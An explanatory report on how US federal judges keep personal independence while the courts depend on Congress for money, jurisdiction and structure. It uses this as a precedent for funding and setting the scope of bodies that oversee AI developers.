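# Judicial dependence on Congress as a precedent for funding AI oversight bodies

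## What does it mean to say that judges are independent but the judiciary is not?

Federal judges in the United States keep their posts for life unless they misbehave, and Congress may not cut their pay. But the courts themselves depend on Congress, which decides how much money they get, which cases most of them may hear, and whether any court below the Supreme Court exists. Americans have argued since the 1780s over whether this mixture protects honest judging or endangers it. The argument now also matters to people who design bodies to test, audit or supervise the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, because they too have to settle where a body's money comes from and who decides what it may examine.

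### The judge's two protections

Both protections are in one sentence of Article III of the Constitution, which covers the federal courts. Judges "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive a salary "which shall not be diminished during their Continuance in Office".

The Heritage Foundation's *The Good Behavior Clause* explains that "good behaviour" is a legal term for holding an office for life in the absence of misconduct. Congress can remove a judge by impeachment, in which the House of Representatives brings charges and the Senate tries them, but by long practice it does not remove judges for their rulings. *Independent Judges, Dependent Judiciary* (2002), by the political scientist John Ferejohn and the legal scholar Larry Kramer, reports that of the nearly 2,800 people who had served as federal judges by then, the House had impeached thirteen and the Senate had removed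 seven. Perhaps twenty more had resigned to avoid an investigation.

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic reasons for the two protections in *The Federalist 78*, written in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He began with the weakness of courts. The executive holds the sword, and the legislature holds the purse, meaning the power to decide how much money a body gets, when, and on what conditions. Judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments. Hamilton concluded that courts alone pose little danger to anyone's liberty. He also concluded that the other branches could easily intimidate them, and that permanent office was the best defence he could find against this.

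Hamilton defended permanent tenure for judges because they would have to declare unconstitutional laws void. The Constitution forbids Congress to pass certain kinds of law, and the prohibition means little unless somebody will strike such laws down. Hamilton argued that judges on short commissions would be poorly suited to this task, because they would lean towards the president or Congress if either controlled reappointment, and would court popularity if the voters did. He also argued that few people have both the necessary learning and the necessary honesty, and that those few would not give up a lucrative practice for a temporary seat.

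*The Federalist 79* addresses judges' pay, warning that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Some state constitutions, including that of Massachusetts, had promised judges permanent salaries, but Hamilton knew that legislatures had sometimes evaded these vague promises. The federal rule is therefore more precise. Congress may raise judges' pay, because money loses value over a working lifetime, but it may never lower the pay of a judge already in office. Congress can still reduce the real value of judges' salaries by refusing to adjust them for inflation.

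### What the Constitution leaves to Congress

Apart from the Supreme Court, Article III provides only for "such inferior Courts as the Congress may from time to time ordain and establish". Congress therefore created the trial and appeals courts that handle nearly all federal cases through ordinary legislation. According to *Judicial Independence*, a set of talking points from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, this wording gave Congress the most say over the structure of the court system. Congress can also abolish courts it has created. In 1802, a newly elected majority abolished courts that its defeated opponents had set up the year before.

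Congress also controls most of the courts' jurisdiction, the set of cases a court may hear. Article III lists the kinds of dispute that federal courts can decide, and Congress chooses from the list. *The Exceptions Clause and Congressional Control over Supreme Court Jurisdiction* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) points out that Congress has never given the courts the whole list. For example, a lawsuit between citizens of different states can begin in a federal court on that ground only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The Supreme Court has a small, fixed set of cases, those that involve ambassadors or in which a state is a party. Its other cases reach it on appeal, "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". How far those exceptions may go is unsettled. Some scholars think the power is almost unlimited, while others hold that Congress may not use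 it to destroy the Court's role as final judge of constitutional questions.

The salary clause is the only part of the Constitution that covers money for the courts. The document "makes no mention of budgets", according to *Interdependent federal judiciaries*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The courts depend on appropriations, money that Congress approves, usually for one year at a time.

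The constitutional guarantees cover only the part of the Supreme Court's budget that pays the justices, which is less than 2 per cent. According to *Where Congress controls the court* (2025), by the law professor Stephen Wermiel, the Court's annual budget is close to $153 million. The chief justice earns $317,500 and each of the eight associate justices $303,600, for a total of about $2.7 million. Congress has discretion over the rest, including staff pay and the upkeep of the building. It examines the Court's request more gently than those of executive agencies, but only by custom.

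Hamilton wrote that the judicial power could never be fully separate from the legislative where judges lived on the legislature's "occasional grants". He had the judges' own pay in mind, which the salary clause protected. But the courts have since grown from what Ferejohn and Kramer call a modest operation into an organisation with more than 30,000 staff, and Congress funds that organisation through occasional grants.

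### A secure judge in an exposed court

Decisional independence is the freedom of an individual judge or evaluator to reach a finding without fear of punishment for it. Institutional dependence means that others can cut a body's money or powers, or abolish it, even if its members are personally secure. Writers on the courts do not all use the same terms. Deanell Tacha, a federal appeals judge, drew a similar distinction between individual and institutional independence in *Independence of the Judiciary for the Third Century*. But the legal scholar Martin Redish, in *Federal Judicial Independence*, uses "institutional independence" to mean the guarantees of tenure and salary, which this report treats as protections for the individual judge.

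An invented case shows how judges can be independent while the judiciary is not. Helen Marsh, a federal trial judge, rules that a popular new federal law is unconstitutional. Members of Congress are furious, but they cannot dismiss her or cut her pay. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not pass a law reopening a court's final judgment. The government can appeal, but an appeal is the ordinary remedy for a judge's mistake and does not threaten her independence.

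Suppose instead that Congress acts against the whole court. It freezes the money for clerks and guards, and the Senate leaves a vacant seat empty. A new statute sends future disputes of this kind to a tribunal inside a government agency, with only a narrow right of appeal to the courts. A year later, Marsh has the same post and salary, and she can still rule as she likes on the cases before her. But fewer important cases reach her, and the remaining ones take longer. These measures affect a colleague who would have upheld the law just as much as they affect Marsh.

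The story draws on real events. Tacha recalled that in years when money was short, courts had suspended civil jury trials and stopped paying the lawyers they appoint for defendants who cannot afford one. More recently, the judiciary has publicly asked Congress for money for judges' security and for those defence lawyers, according to the watchdog group CREW in *The judiciary is reasserting its constitutional authority*.

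The invented case is less realistic in having a single ruling provoke Congress. Ferejohn and Kramer stress that lawmakers can seldom aim Congress's tools at one judge or one decision. Pressure usually builds over years against a run of rulings. Ferejohn and Kramer also believe that the mere possibility of such pressure has taught federal judges to restrain themselves, a claim that needs its own evidence. The case does show how that possibility would have to influence a judge. Marsh has nothing to fear for herself. If she hesitates next time, it will be because she is worried about her colleagues, her staff and the people waiting for a trial date, and guaranteeing her own salary does not remove that worry.

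### Why anyone would want a dependent court

The framers protected judges' salaries but not the courts' budgets or jurisdiction, and many of their critics thought the judges had too much protection already. Most governments of the time that appointed judges during good behaviour still let the legislature vote them out. An opponent of the Constitution who signed as "Brutus" warned, in a passage that the Federal Judicial Center quotes, that judges under the Constitution would not answer to voters, lawmakers or any other "power under heaven". Viet Dinh, a law professor at Georgetown University, restated the worry in *Threats to judicial independence, real & imagined* (2008), arguing that the protection for judges who apply the law faithfully against public opinion applies equally to judges who write their personal preferences into the law.

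Ferejohn and Kramer think judicial independence and accountability are means to an end, and that many commentators mistake them for ends when they infer that a country must trade one against the other and accept some loss of each. On their account, legislators adopt a law as a general commitment, by a public process, but are later tempted to bend it in particular cases to help a friend or satisfy an angry majority. Giving those cases to somebody whom the legislators cannot punish makes the commitment believable. Independence is meant to make judges decide for the kind of reason a lawyer could state openly in court, such as the strength of a statutory argument, rather than because of the size of a party's campaign donations.

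The same purpose also justifies holding judges accountable. Freeing judges from pressure to ignore the law also frees them from pressure to follow it, and judges have friends, investments and ideologies like everyone else. Ferejohn and Kramer argue that even unbiased judges of superhuman intelligence would have to choose among several respectable methods of interpreting the law. Each method leads predictably to different results, and there is no purely legal ground for preferring one set of results to another. The choice is partly political, so in a democracy the public has some claim to influence it.

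Independence and accountability thus both serve what the two scholars call a well-functioning system of adjudication, and a designer may give up some of either if that makes the system work better. In their view, even electing judges, which alarms many lawyers, is not wrong in itself, provided other parts of the system make up for the damage to independence.

This is a persuasive way to decide what to argue about, but it settles rather little. Ferejohn and Kramer explicitly take no position on whether federal judges have too much independence or too little, and calling independence a means does not show how much of it a court can lose before the reasons for its decisions begin to change. Their standard also depends on lawyers sharing an understanding of which arguments count. AI evaluation is a much younger field, in which competent people disagree about which dangers to test for and how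 bad a result has to be before anyone should act on it. Outsiders therefore have at least as strong a claim to question an evaluator's choice of method as to question a judge's.

### The bodies that oversee AI developers

An AI oversight body is any public or private organisation that evaluates, audits, licenses or supervises AI developers from outside. Its scope, which takes the place of a court's jurisdiction, defines which systems and risks it may examine, what access it has, and what it may publish. An auditee is the company or public body whose conduct it examines. There are four main kinds of oversight body, and each involves different disputes over funding.

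**Government institutes** are public bodies that test AI models and advise ministers and officials. They also do work that no single company would pay for, such as the UK AI Security Institute's role as secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is written by experts from many institutions. An institute funded by appropriations doesn't need to please the companies it tests, but it does need to please a government that may be eager to attract AI investment or stay ahead of a rival country. These institutes are the bodies that most resemble federal courts, though their staff rarely have anything like a judge's tenure.

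**Independent verification organisations** (IVOs) are private bodies that a public authority designates or licenses to check AI systems against set criteria. The model resembles financial auditing, where a private firm inspects a company's accounts under public rules. If the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient, since a dissatisfied developer can hire a competitor the next year. Supporters reply that the authority can withdraw a lax verifier's licence, but this threat deters laxity only if the authority has the staff and the will to notice it.

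**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work within an AI company with access close to an employee's. Other evaluators work from more distance, testing a model through a connection the company provides or reviewing the company's own account of the risks. Developers say they want such scrutiny. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

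The dispute over evaluators' independence concerns access at least as much as fees. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, citing the sensitivity of the information OpenAI had shared. The arrangement is no evidence that OpenAI altered a finding, but it does mean that OpenAI controlled part of the evaluator's scope. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still lose its access. Publication can also make the relationship easier to inspect. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix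 on the differences.

**Boards created by a company** review its safety decisions, or hold certain powers over its management, under a charter the company wrote. They barely count as outside bodies. Their members may have fixed terms and a guaranteed budget, which give them a good deal of decisional independence. But the founders or shareholders can often amend the charter, much as Congress can rewrite the statutes that establish the lower courts, and few people outside the company would have a right to object.

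In all four cases someone other than the overseer controls its funding, and often the same party sets its scope. Should the designers of such bodies treat the American arrangement, in which judges have secure positions but their courts depend on Congress, as a guide, a warning or a poor comparison? If an overseer has to depend on someone, which protections of its funding, scope and tenure would still hold after it published a finding that its funder disliked?

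## How does Congress control the courts' money, jurisdiction and structure?

Congress votes on the courts' money every year. It alters their jurisdiction less often, and it has very rarely abolished a court or changed the number of justices to get its way. The Supreme Court has ruled several times on Congress's power over judges' pay and jurisdiction but hardly ever on its power to abolish courts, so the legal limits on abolition are less clear.

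### How the courts ask for money

The courts' budget request for each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October, begins with the Judicial Conference. This body of 26 judges, headed by the chief justice, makes policy for the federal courts. Its budget committee works out what the trial and appeals courts need, along with the cost of security, jurors and lawyers for defendants who cannot afford their own. The Supreme Court and several smaller bodies prepare their own requests, according to *Statement of Honorable Amy J. St. Eve* (2025), the committee chair's testimony to a House subcommittee.

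The White House normally decides what an executive agency may ask Congress for, but it has no such power over the courts. By law, the president must include their request in the national budget unchanged (Congressional Research Service, 2015), though Congress may still approve whatever sum it likes.

In each chamber, one appropriations subcommittee writes the bill that funds the courts, the Treasury, the District of Columbia and, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* for 2026, more than two dozen independent agencies. The courts therefore compete for money with tax collection and consumer-safety inspection. The Judicial Conference's budget committee recently discussed whether a different subcommittee would give the courts steadier funding, but declined to recommend a change.

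*The Judiciary Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Summary* (2026), by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, divides the judiciary's budget into discretionary and mandatory funding. Congress sets discretionary funding each year. Mandatory funding pays for judges' salaries and retirement, and other laws determine the amount. For fiscal year 2027, the judiciary requested $9.7 billion in discretionary funding and $826.5 million in mandatory funding.

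| Millions of dollars, rounded | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the lower courts | 6,005 | 6,139 | 6,451 |
| Lawyers for poor defendants | 1,451 | 1,766 | 1,793 |
| Court security | 750 | 892 | 921 |
| Jurors | 58 | 19 | 37 |
| Supreme Court | 164 | 205 | 225 |
| Other courts and support bodies | 217 | 224 | 235 |
| **All discretionary** | **8,644** | **9,245** | **9,662** |
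| **Mandatory** | **839** | **854** | **827** |
| **Total** | **9,484** | **10,098** | **10,488** |

The 2026 column counts $30 million for the Supreme Court that Congress had not yet passed when the judiciary drew up its figures.

Only about 8 per cent of the 2027 request is mandatory money, which does not depend on the yearly vote, and the Constitution guarantees less than that. Of the mandatory money, $274 million goes to retirement funds, whose beneficiaries include retired bankruptcy and magistrate judges, whom Article III does not cover. The remaining $553 million, about 5 per cent of the request, pays judges' salaries and benefits, including those of bankruptcy judges.

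The courts have one modest source of their own money, the fees they charge, chiefly for filing cases. The judiciary subtracts this income before telling Congress how much it needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judiciary Budget Request for FY2027* (2026). The Judicial Conference sets many of the fees under powers Congress has given it. It raised the fee for opening an appeal from $600 to $665, effective 1 December 2026.

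Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would give the judiciary about $10 billion. The Federal Bar Association (2026) put the discretionary part at $9.6 billion, $36 million below the request. The courts did well compared with the other bodies in the bill, which would cut total spending by 3.8 per cent and the Small Business Administration's funding by 22 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version only on 16 November. Meanwhile, Congress had passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally continues spending at an earlier level. It runs to 11 December, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026).

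### The shortages of 2025

A full-year continuing resolution can seriously harm the courts. In March 2025 Congress passed one that held every part of the judiciary to its 2024 budget. St. Eve testified that more than half of the judiciary's accounts were still funded at their 2023 level, although costs had risen, partly because Congress had allowed federal pay increases without funding them.

Defence lawyers felt the shortage most directly. The Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to a lawyer, and for those who cannot pay, courts appoint either a salaried public defender or a private lawyer (a panel attorney). The money for panel attorneys ran out in July 2025. In September, U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Budget Crisis Could Worsen, Conference Is Told* (2025) estimated that $76 million in payments would have to wait until the new fiscal year in October. But that year began with a 43-day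 government shutdown, and the lawyers waited until mid-November. By then, unpaid bills had reached about $98 million, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026).

Some of these lawyers drew on their retirement savings or drove for Uber, Fortune (2025) reported, and federal courts paused or dismissed cases. Several experienced lawyers in North Dakota resigned from the panel. The judiciary could not pay investigators, interpreters and expert witnesses for the defence either, and U.S. Courts reported that judges feared defendants would spend longer in jail awaiting trial. Public defenders' offices could not hire for 16 months.

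The freeze also delayed dozens of projects to protect judges, according to Roll Call's *Federal judge stresses need for more court security funding* (2025). The Marshals Service, which guards the courts, counted 57 per cent more serious security incidents involving judges in fiscal 2025 than in the year before.

The funding shortfall harmed defendants and lawyers, but there is little sign that Congress meant it as punishment. The same law froze budgets across the government because Congress had not agreed on a detailed budget, and the judiciary's requests for exceptions failed. The law also gave the courts more than twice what they needed for jurors, leaving over $26 million in that account while lawyers went unpaid.

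Judges warned that funding shortfalls would worsen in 2026. An early House bill would have stopped panel attorneys' pay for 77 days from about 11 June, the longest gap in the programme's history, and a further freeze would have left the judiciary about $800 million short. Neither happened, and the final act for 2026 raised discretionary funding by 7 per cent, with 22 per cent more for defence lawyers and 19 per cent more for security. Judges had lobbied intensely, and Congress repaired most of the damage within a year.

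### Two justices before the appropriators

On 14 July 2026, Justices Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett testified in support of the Supreme Court's funding request, the first appearance by justices before Congress since 2019. They cited growing threats to their safety, Weiss (2026) reports in *Justices make rare personal plea to Congress for more security funding*. The Court requested $228 million, including the justices' pay, about 50% more than the budget Wermiel had described the year before. The largest new item was $14.6 million for 84 more staff to extend the Supreme Court Police's protection of justices' homes and families.

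The Court had finished its term two weeks earlier, after ruling against President Donald Trump on tariffs and citizenship and giving presidents more power to fire federal officials. Roll Call's *Justices to face Congress after contentious court rulings* (2026) predicted questions about the cases. The committee's account of the House hearing, *The Purse and the Gavel* (2026), describes members asking mostly about guards, drones, computer systems and staffing, though one raised the 2022 leak of the Court's draft abortion ruling. That account quotes only Republicans and may omit sharper exchanges.

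The budget process gives Congress a rare chance to question justices. Chief Justice John Roberts had earlier declined a Democratic senator's invitation to discuss the Court's ethics, but it is harder to refuse a committee that is deciding how much the Court can spend on guards.

### The executive as landlord

The courts depend on the executive for much of what they buy with their appropriation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, charges the courts rent, and money for new courthouses comes from GSA's budget. Courthouse guards work under contracts run mainly by the Marshals Service, part of the Department of Justice. The department's lawyers argue before the same judges, and its prosecutors determine much of the courts' workload because judges must hear whatever cases they bring.

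Judges have wanted control of their own buildings since 1989. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) recorded a first practical step in March towards taking them over from the General Services Administration, citing the agency's poor performance for the courts and changes in its organisation and staff. The judiciary would start with buildings in at most ten of the 94 judicial districts and could hand them back after about two years. It asked for $0.8 million for three staff to explore the plan. Even if the transfer succeeds, Congress will still decide how much the courts can spend on their buildings.

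### Pay that may shrink but not fall

The salary clause does not protect judges against inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and judges' pay by 1 per cent, a salary loses about 18 per cent of its purchasing power in ten years. Judges received a 1 per cent rise in January 2026, and the 2027 request assumes none.

In the 1970s Congress cancelled or reduced scheduled pay rises for judges in four successive years, and a group of trial judges sued, with some success. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the two laws that had come into force before the new pay rates did, because a judge has no right to a rise that has not yet begun. It ruled against the other two because they cut salaries that judges had already started to earn. The president had signed one of them on the day the new rates began, but after they had taken effect.

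In *United States v. Hatter* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could make sitting federal judges pay Medicare and Social Security taxes that they had not previously paid. The Court allowed the Medicare tax because it applied to judges and other federal employees alike. But it held that the Social Security tax unlawfully reduced judges' pay, because Congress had designed the change so that sitting judges had to pay while almost all other federal employees could avoid doing so.

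A third case, *Beer v. United States* (2012), weakened the rule in *Will*. In 1989 Congress limited judges' outside earnings and in return promised them yearly cost-of-living adjustments, but it then blocked the adjustments in several years. A federal appeals court held that the promise was definite enough for judges to rely on when they took or kept their posts, and that Congress could not withdraw it from them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In 2014 a trial judge's salary rose from $174,000 to $199,100.

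The victory is limited because, under the 1989 law, a judge's pay adjustment may not exceed the general rise for civil servants. If Congress and the president hold down everybody's pay, judges' pay can lawfully fall behind too. The pay cases give judges much stronger protection against being singled out for worse treatment than against a slow general decline.

### Taking cases away from the courts

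Jurisdiction stripping means passing a law that takes a class of cases away from the courts, often in response to rulings the legislature dislikes. The most famous example is *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). After the Civil War, the army governed much of the South, and it arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles attacking military rule. McCardle sought a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, and appealed to the Supreme Court. After the justices heard arguments, Congress feared the Court would strike down military government and repealed the law that had allowed the appeal. The Court accepted the repeal and dismissed the case.

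Supporters of broad congressional power over the Supreme Court's jurisdiction still rely on *Ex parte McCardle*. But the justices noted at the end of that opinion that Congress's repeal affected only one route to the Court. Within months, Edward Yerger, another prisoner of the army in Mississippi, tried an older route, and in *Ex parte Yerger* (1869) the justices agreed that they could hear his case. The government then handed Yerger over to the civilian authorities, so the Court never ruled on whether the army could try civilians there. Together, the cases show that Congress may close one route to the Court while another stays open, but they do not settle whether it may close them all.

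Congress has more freedom with the lower courts. For decades federal judges had issued injunctions, orders forbidding certain conduct, against striking workers and their unions. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 took away most of their power to issue them in labour disputes. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1938 and treated Congress's authority over lower courts' jurisdiction as beyond question. The Act best fits the textbook picture of jurisdiction stripping, in which lawmakers respond to a long run of unpopular rulings by taking the subject away from the judges who made them.

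Most attempts in Congress to stop federal courts from hearing particular kinds of cases have failed. In 1958 the Senate narrowly rejected a bill that would have barred the Supreme Court from hearing several kinds of cases about suspected communists. In the following decades, members of Congress tried to remove cases about school prayer, abortion and busing to integrate schools. In 2004 the House passed bills to keep federal courts from hearing challenges to the Pledge of Allegiance and to part of a law on same-sex marriage, but both bills died in the Senate.

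One reason for these failures is that a law stripping courts of jurisdiction can preserve the ruling its sponsors oppose. If no federal court may hear school prayer cases, the Supreme Court's existing decisions still bind state courts, and the Supreme Court can no longer overrule them. Lawmakers who want a different rule usually do better to wait for new justices. Many members of both parties have also disliked the idea of stripping jurisdiction because they knew their opponents would one day be able to do the same.

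Two laws passed in 1996 survived in court because they were narrower. One restricted habeas corpus for people convicted in state courts, setting a one-year deadline and requiring an appeals court's permission for a second petition. It also barred prisoners from asking the Supreme Court to review a decision to refuse permission. The Court upheld that bar in *Felker v. Turpin* (1996), noting that a prisoner could still petition it directly, much as Yerger had. The other law limited court review of deportation orders. In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), the Court read the 1996 provisions as leaving habeas corpus available to immigrants, because Congress had not clearly stated otherwise.

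In 2006 Congress explicitly stripped the courts of jurisdiction over habeas corpus petitions from foreigners whom the government held as enemy combatants at Guantánamo Bay. The Court struck the provision down by five votes to four in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus only in rebellion or invasion, and the majority found the substitute procedure too weak. Across these cases the judges fairly consistently interpreted jurisdiction-stripping laws narrowly if they could, and looked for another route to court. In *Boumediene* they found neither an ambiguity in the law nor an adequate alternative.

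A separate limit dates from *United States v. Klein* (1872), in which the Court held that Congress may not use jurisdiction to dictate the result of a case. *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) showed that the scope of this limit is uncertain. David Patchak lived near land in Michigan that the government had taken into trust for a Native American tribe, which built a casino there. He challenged the trust decision, and in 2012 the Supreme Court let his suit proceed. Two years later Congress ordered federal courts to dismiss any suit about that land.

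Patchak lost by six votes to three. Four justices reasoned that Congress had changed the law by removing jurisdiction, which it may do even while a case is under way. Two more voted for the government on the narrower ground that Congress had restored the government's immunity from suit. The three dissenters thought Congress had picked the winner. No rationale won a majority, so the decision is a weak precedent, but it is still an exception to Ferejohn and Kramer's observation that Congress can seldom target a single dispute. Patchak did not have a final judgment, which is what the Constitution protects most clearly.

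### Giving cases to less protected judges

Congress can also leave a right in place but send disputes about it to someone other than an Article III judge. It has authorised 874 posts for judges with Article III's protections, including those on the Supreme Court, but many other officials decide cases under federal law without those protections. The Court of Federal Claims, for example, hears claims for money against the federal government. Its 16 judges serve 15-year terms, and the Constitution guarantees neither their tenure nor their pay.

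Bankruptcy judges serve 14-year terms and full-time magistrate judges serve eight-year terms, but other federal judges appoint them, which keeps control of their careers within the judiciary. Immigration judges, who decide whether people may stay in the country, are much less protected because they are employees of the Department of Justice, which has dismissed dozens of them since 2025.

Congress's power to assign cases to agencies instead of courts depends on the kind of right in dispute. Congress has wide freedom to assign cases about what lawyers call public rights, such as disputes over government benefits, immigration or customs duties. It has much less freedom to assign private disputes of the kind that courts have always decided, such as one person's claim against another for breach of contract. The Supreme Court tightened the limit in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), holding that the Securities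 and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud, because the accused had a right to a jury in a regular court.

Moving cases from courts to agency tribunals attracts less attention than openly stripping courts of jurisdiction, partly because it has a respectable purpose. Agencies handle enormous numbers of similar claims, and specialists may decide them faster and more consistently. But a tribunal designed for efficiency can still move decisions from judges whom the government cannot dismiss to officials whom it can.

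### Abolishing courts and changing their size

Early in 1801, in its last weeks in power after losing the election, the Federalist party created 16 appeals judgeships, which President John Adams filled with allies. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law creating the judgeships in 1802. The judges lost their courts and salaries, although the Constitution promised them office during good behaviour. Congress also cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, so the justices did not meet for over a year and could not rule quickly on the repeal.

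When a challenge reached the Supreme Court in *Stuart v. Laird* (1803), the justices upheld the repeal's transfer of cases to other courts but avoided the harder question of whether abolishing a court lawfully removed its judges. The Court has never squarely answered that question. Later practice has been more favorable to judges. When Congress abolished the unpopular Commerce Court in 1913, it kept the remaining judges in office and moved them to other courts. A judge whose court was abolished today could cite that practice and make a strong argument from the text of Article III.

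The Constitution does not fix the number of justices either, and Congress changed it several times in the nineteenth century, sometimes for openly political reasons. In 1866 it voted to shrink the Court from ten seats to seven as justices left, which denied President Andrew Johnson appointments. In 1869 it set the number at nine.

The last serious attempt to change the number of Supreme Court justices was Franklin Roosevelt's in 1937, after the Court had struck down important parts of the New Deal, his economic recovery programme. Roosevelt proposed an extra justice for each one who stayed on past 70, up to six. He presented the plan as help for an overworked and ageing Court, but few people believed him. Democrats held a huge majority in the Senate and led its Judiciary Committee, but the committee condemned their own president's plan, and in July the Senate sent it back to committee by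 70 votes to 20. By then the Court had begun to uphold New Deal laws, and historians still dispute whether Roosevelt's threat influenced those rulings. No legal rule stopped Roosevelt, and most lawyers agree that Congress could still add justices by an ordinary law.

Congress can also control the courts by declining to enlarge them. Federal law sets the number of judges in each district, and Congress last passed a comprehensive law adding judgeships in 1990. The Federal Bar Association noted in April 2026 that a House bill to add more was waiting on negotiations in the Senate. Each party hesitates to create judgeships that the other party's president might fill.

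### Threats since 2025

In 2025 federal judges blocked many of the Trump administration's policies, and some of its supporters in Congress responded by talking about impeaching judges and closing courts. In March Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters, "We can eliminate an entire district court." He also mentioned Congress's power over the courts' funding, but later said his remarks were meant to illustrate Congress's authority, not to threaten the courts.

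The legislation that followed was less drastic. In April 2025 the House passed a bill to stop trial judges from issuing orders that protect people outside the lawsuit, but it stalled in the Senate. In June the Supreme Court sharply restricted such orders in *Trump v. CASA*. The House also added a clause to that year's tax and spending bill that would have made it harder for judges to punish officials who disobeyed court orders, but the Senate removed it.

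A smaller provision of the same bill became law. It gives the judiciary $2.25 million a year until 2028. Of this, $1.25 million goes to the Administrative Office to assess how much taxpayers bear in costs from court orders that protect people who aren't parties to the lawsuit. The other $1 million goes to the Federal Judicial Center to train judges on the lack of legal authority for such orders. The sum is trivial beside a budget of $10 billion, but Congress is paying the courts' own education agency to teach judges one side of a legal argument, and it could do so without changing anyone's salary or tenure.

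No court closed, and less than a year after Johnson spoke, Congress gave the judiciary the large funding increase of 2026. We can therefore infer little from the threats about how Congress will fund the courts. The threats may still matter if judges take them seriously, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about how judges decide cases.

| Lever | Last serious use | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
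| Yearly appropriation | The freeze of 2025, when panel attorneys went unpaid for about four and a half months | Congress may not cut a sitting judge's salary; the Constitution sets no minimum for the rest of the budget |
| Judges' pay rises | Blocked adjustments between 1995 and 2010, which *Beer* held unlawful | Congress may not cancel a rise that has taken effect or withdraw the adjustments promised in 1989; inflation may still erode pay |
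| Jurisdiction stripping | The Michigan land law of 2014, upheld in *Patchak* | Congress may not reopen final judgments, dictate results or remove habeas corpus without an adequate substitute, except in rebellion or invasion; the outer limit is unsettled |
| Transfer to agencies and other tribunals | In constant use; *Jarkesy* narrowed it in 2024 | Private disputes, and fines for fraud, generally belong in regular courts |
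| Abolishing a court | 1913, when the judges kept their posts; 1802, when they did not | Congress may abolish lower courts; whether their judges then lose office is unsettled |
| Changing the number of justices | The failed plan of 1937; the last actual change was in 1869 | Congress may add seats, but may not remove a sitting justice except by impeachment |

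## Does this control change what judges decide?

Congress seldom punishes the courts, which means either that judges have little to fear from it or that they take care not to provoke it. In several studies, the Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws when Congress was hostile to it, which gives some support to the second explanation. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and few have studied the budget separately from Congress's other powers.

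### How a threat to the courts could restrain a judge

Ferejohn and Kramer argue that dependence on Congress changes rulings because judges who repeatedly anger Congress risk something they value. An underfunded court is an unpleasant place to work, and judges have few ways to defend themselves in public because ethical rules forbid them to discuss pending cases.

Any one of several hundred judges with secure jobs can issue a ruling that provokes Congress to cut the judiciary's budget, and the cut hurts every court. The judiciary cannot count on all of these judges to be tactful. Ferejohn and Kramer argue that it has instead built restraint into its own rules, so a judge who follows precedent will avoid most political trouble without having to think about Congress.

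Some of these rules let higher courts correct individual judges. The losing side can appeal a trial judge's ruling to a panel of three other judges, and the Supreme Court can review the panel's decision. The Supreme Court oversees the whole system, so it has the most reason to stop a ruling that might lead Congress to punish all the courts.

Other rules keep whole classes of dispute away from judges. Under the doctrine of standing, people can sue only over a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The political question doctrine leaves certain subjects to Congress and the president. In 1849, for example, the Supreme Court refused to say which of two rival governments of Rhode Island was lawful. Judges do hear challenges to most economic and social laws, but under deferential review they uphold a law if it has any reasonable connection to a legitimate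 purpose, so the government nearly always wins.

One of the oldest of these rules, the one against giving advisory opinions, shows how prudence and legal principle can mix. In 1793 President George Washington asked the justices for advice on 29 legal questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. Judges of the time often gave such advice, but the justices refused, citing the separation of powers. Ferejohn and Kramer accept this reason as legitimate but doubt that it was the only one. The French Revolution had bitterly divided Americans, and the justices hoped Congress would relieve them of the hated duty of travelling the country to hear cases. With few exceptions, federal courts have declined to give advisory opinions ever since.

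If such rules work, Congress rarely has reason to attack the courts, and its powers can restrain judges without being used. Ferejohn and Kramer therefore predict that the new federal courts would have gone through an early crisis that ended in a political settlement, followed by long periods of calm with occasional conflicts. They also predict that the courts, as the weaker side, would generally have avoided confrontation.

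History fits these predictions loosely. After the fight over the courts that ended in 1803, the Supreme Court struck down no federal law for more than fifty years, though it regularly struck down state laws. Serious conflicts came in 1857, over slavery, and in 1937, over the New Deal. But the theory does not predict when or how often conflicts will occur, which makes it hard to refute. Ferejohn and Kramer left the detailed history for later work.

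Ferejohn and Kramer also wrote in 2002 that the Supreme Court was more assertive than at any time since the early twentieth century, and they expected a reaction if this continued. The Court went on to strike down important parts of federal laws on campaign spending in 2010 and voting rights in 2013. Congress has not added justices, and in 2026 it raised the Court's budget. Ferejohn and Kramer could reply that divided government has weakened the threat from Congress, since they had suggested this as a possible reason for the Court's boldness.

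They recognised that judges in the system they described might be too timid, giving way to imaginary threats as well as real ones. They left the question open, but were inclined to see John Marshall, the chief justice during the early crisis, as shrewd rather than cowardly for avoiding a fight he would probably have lost.

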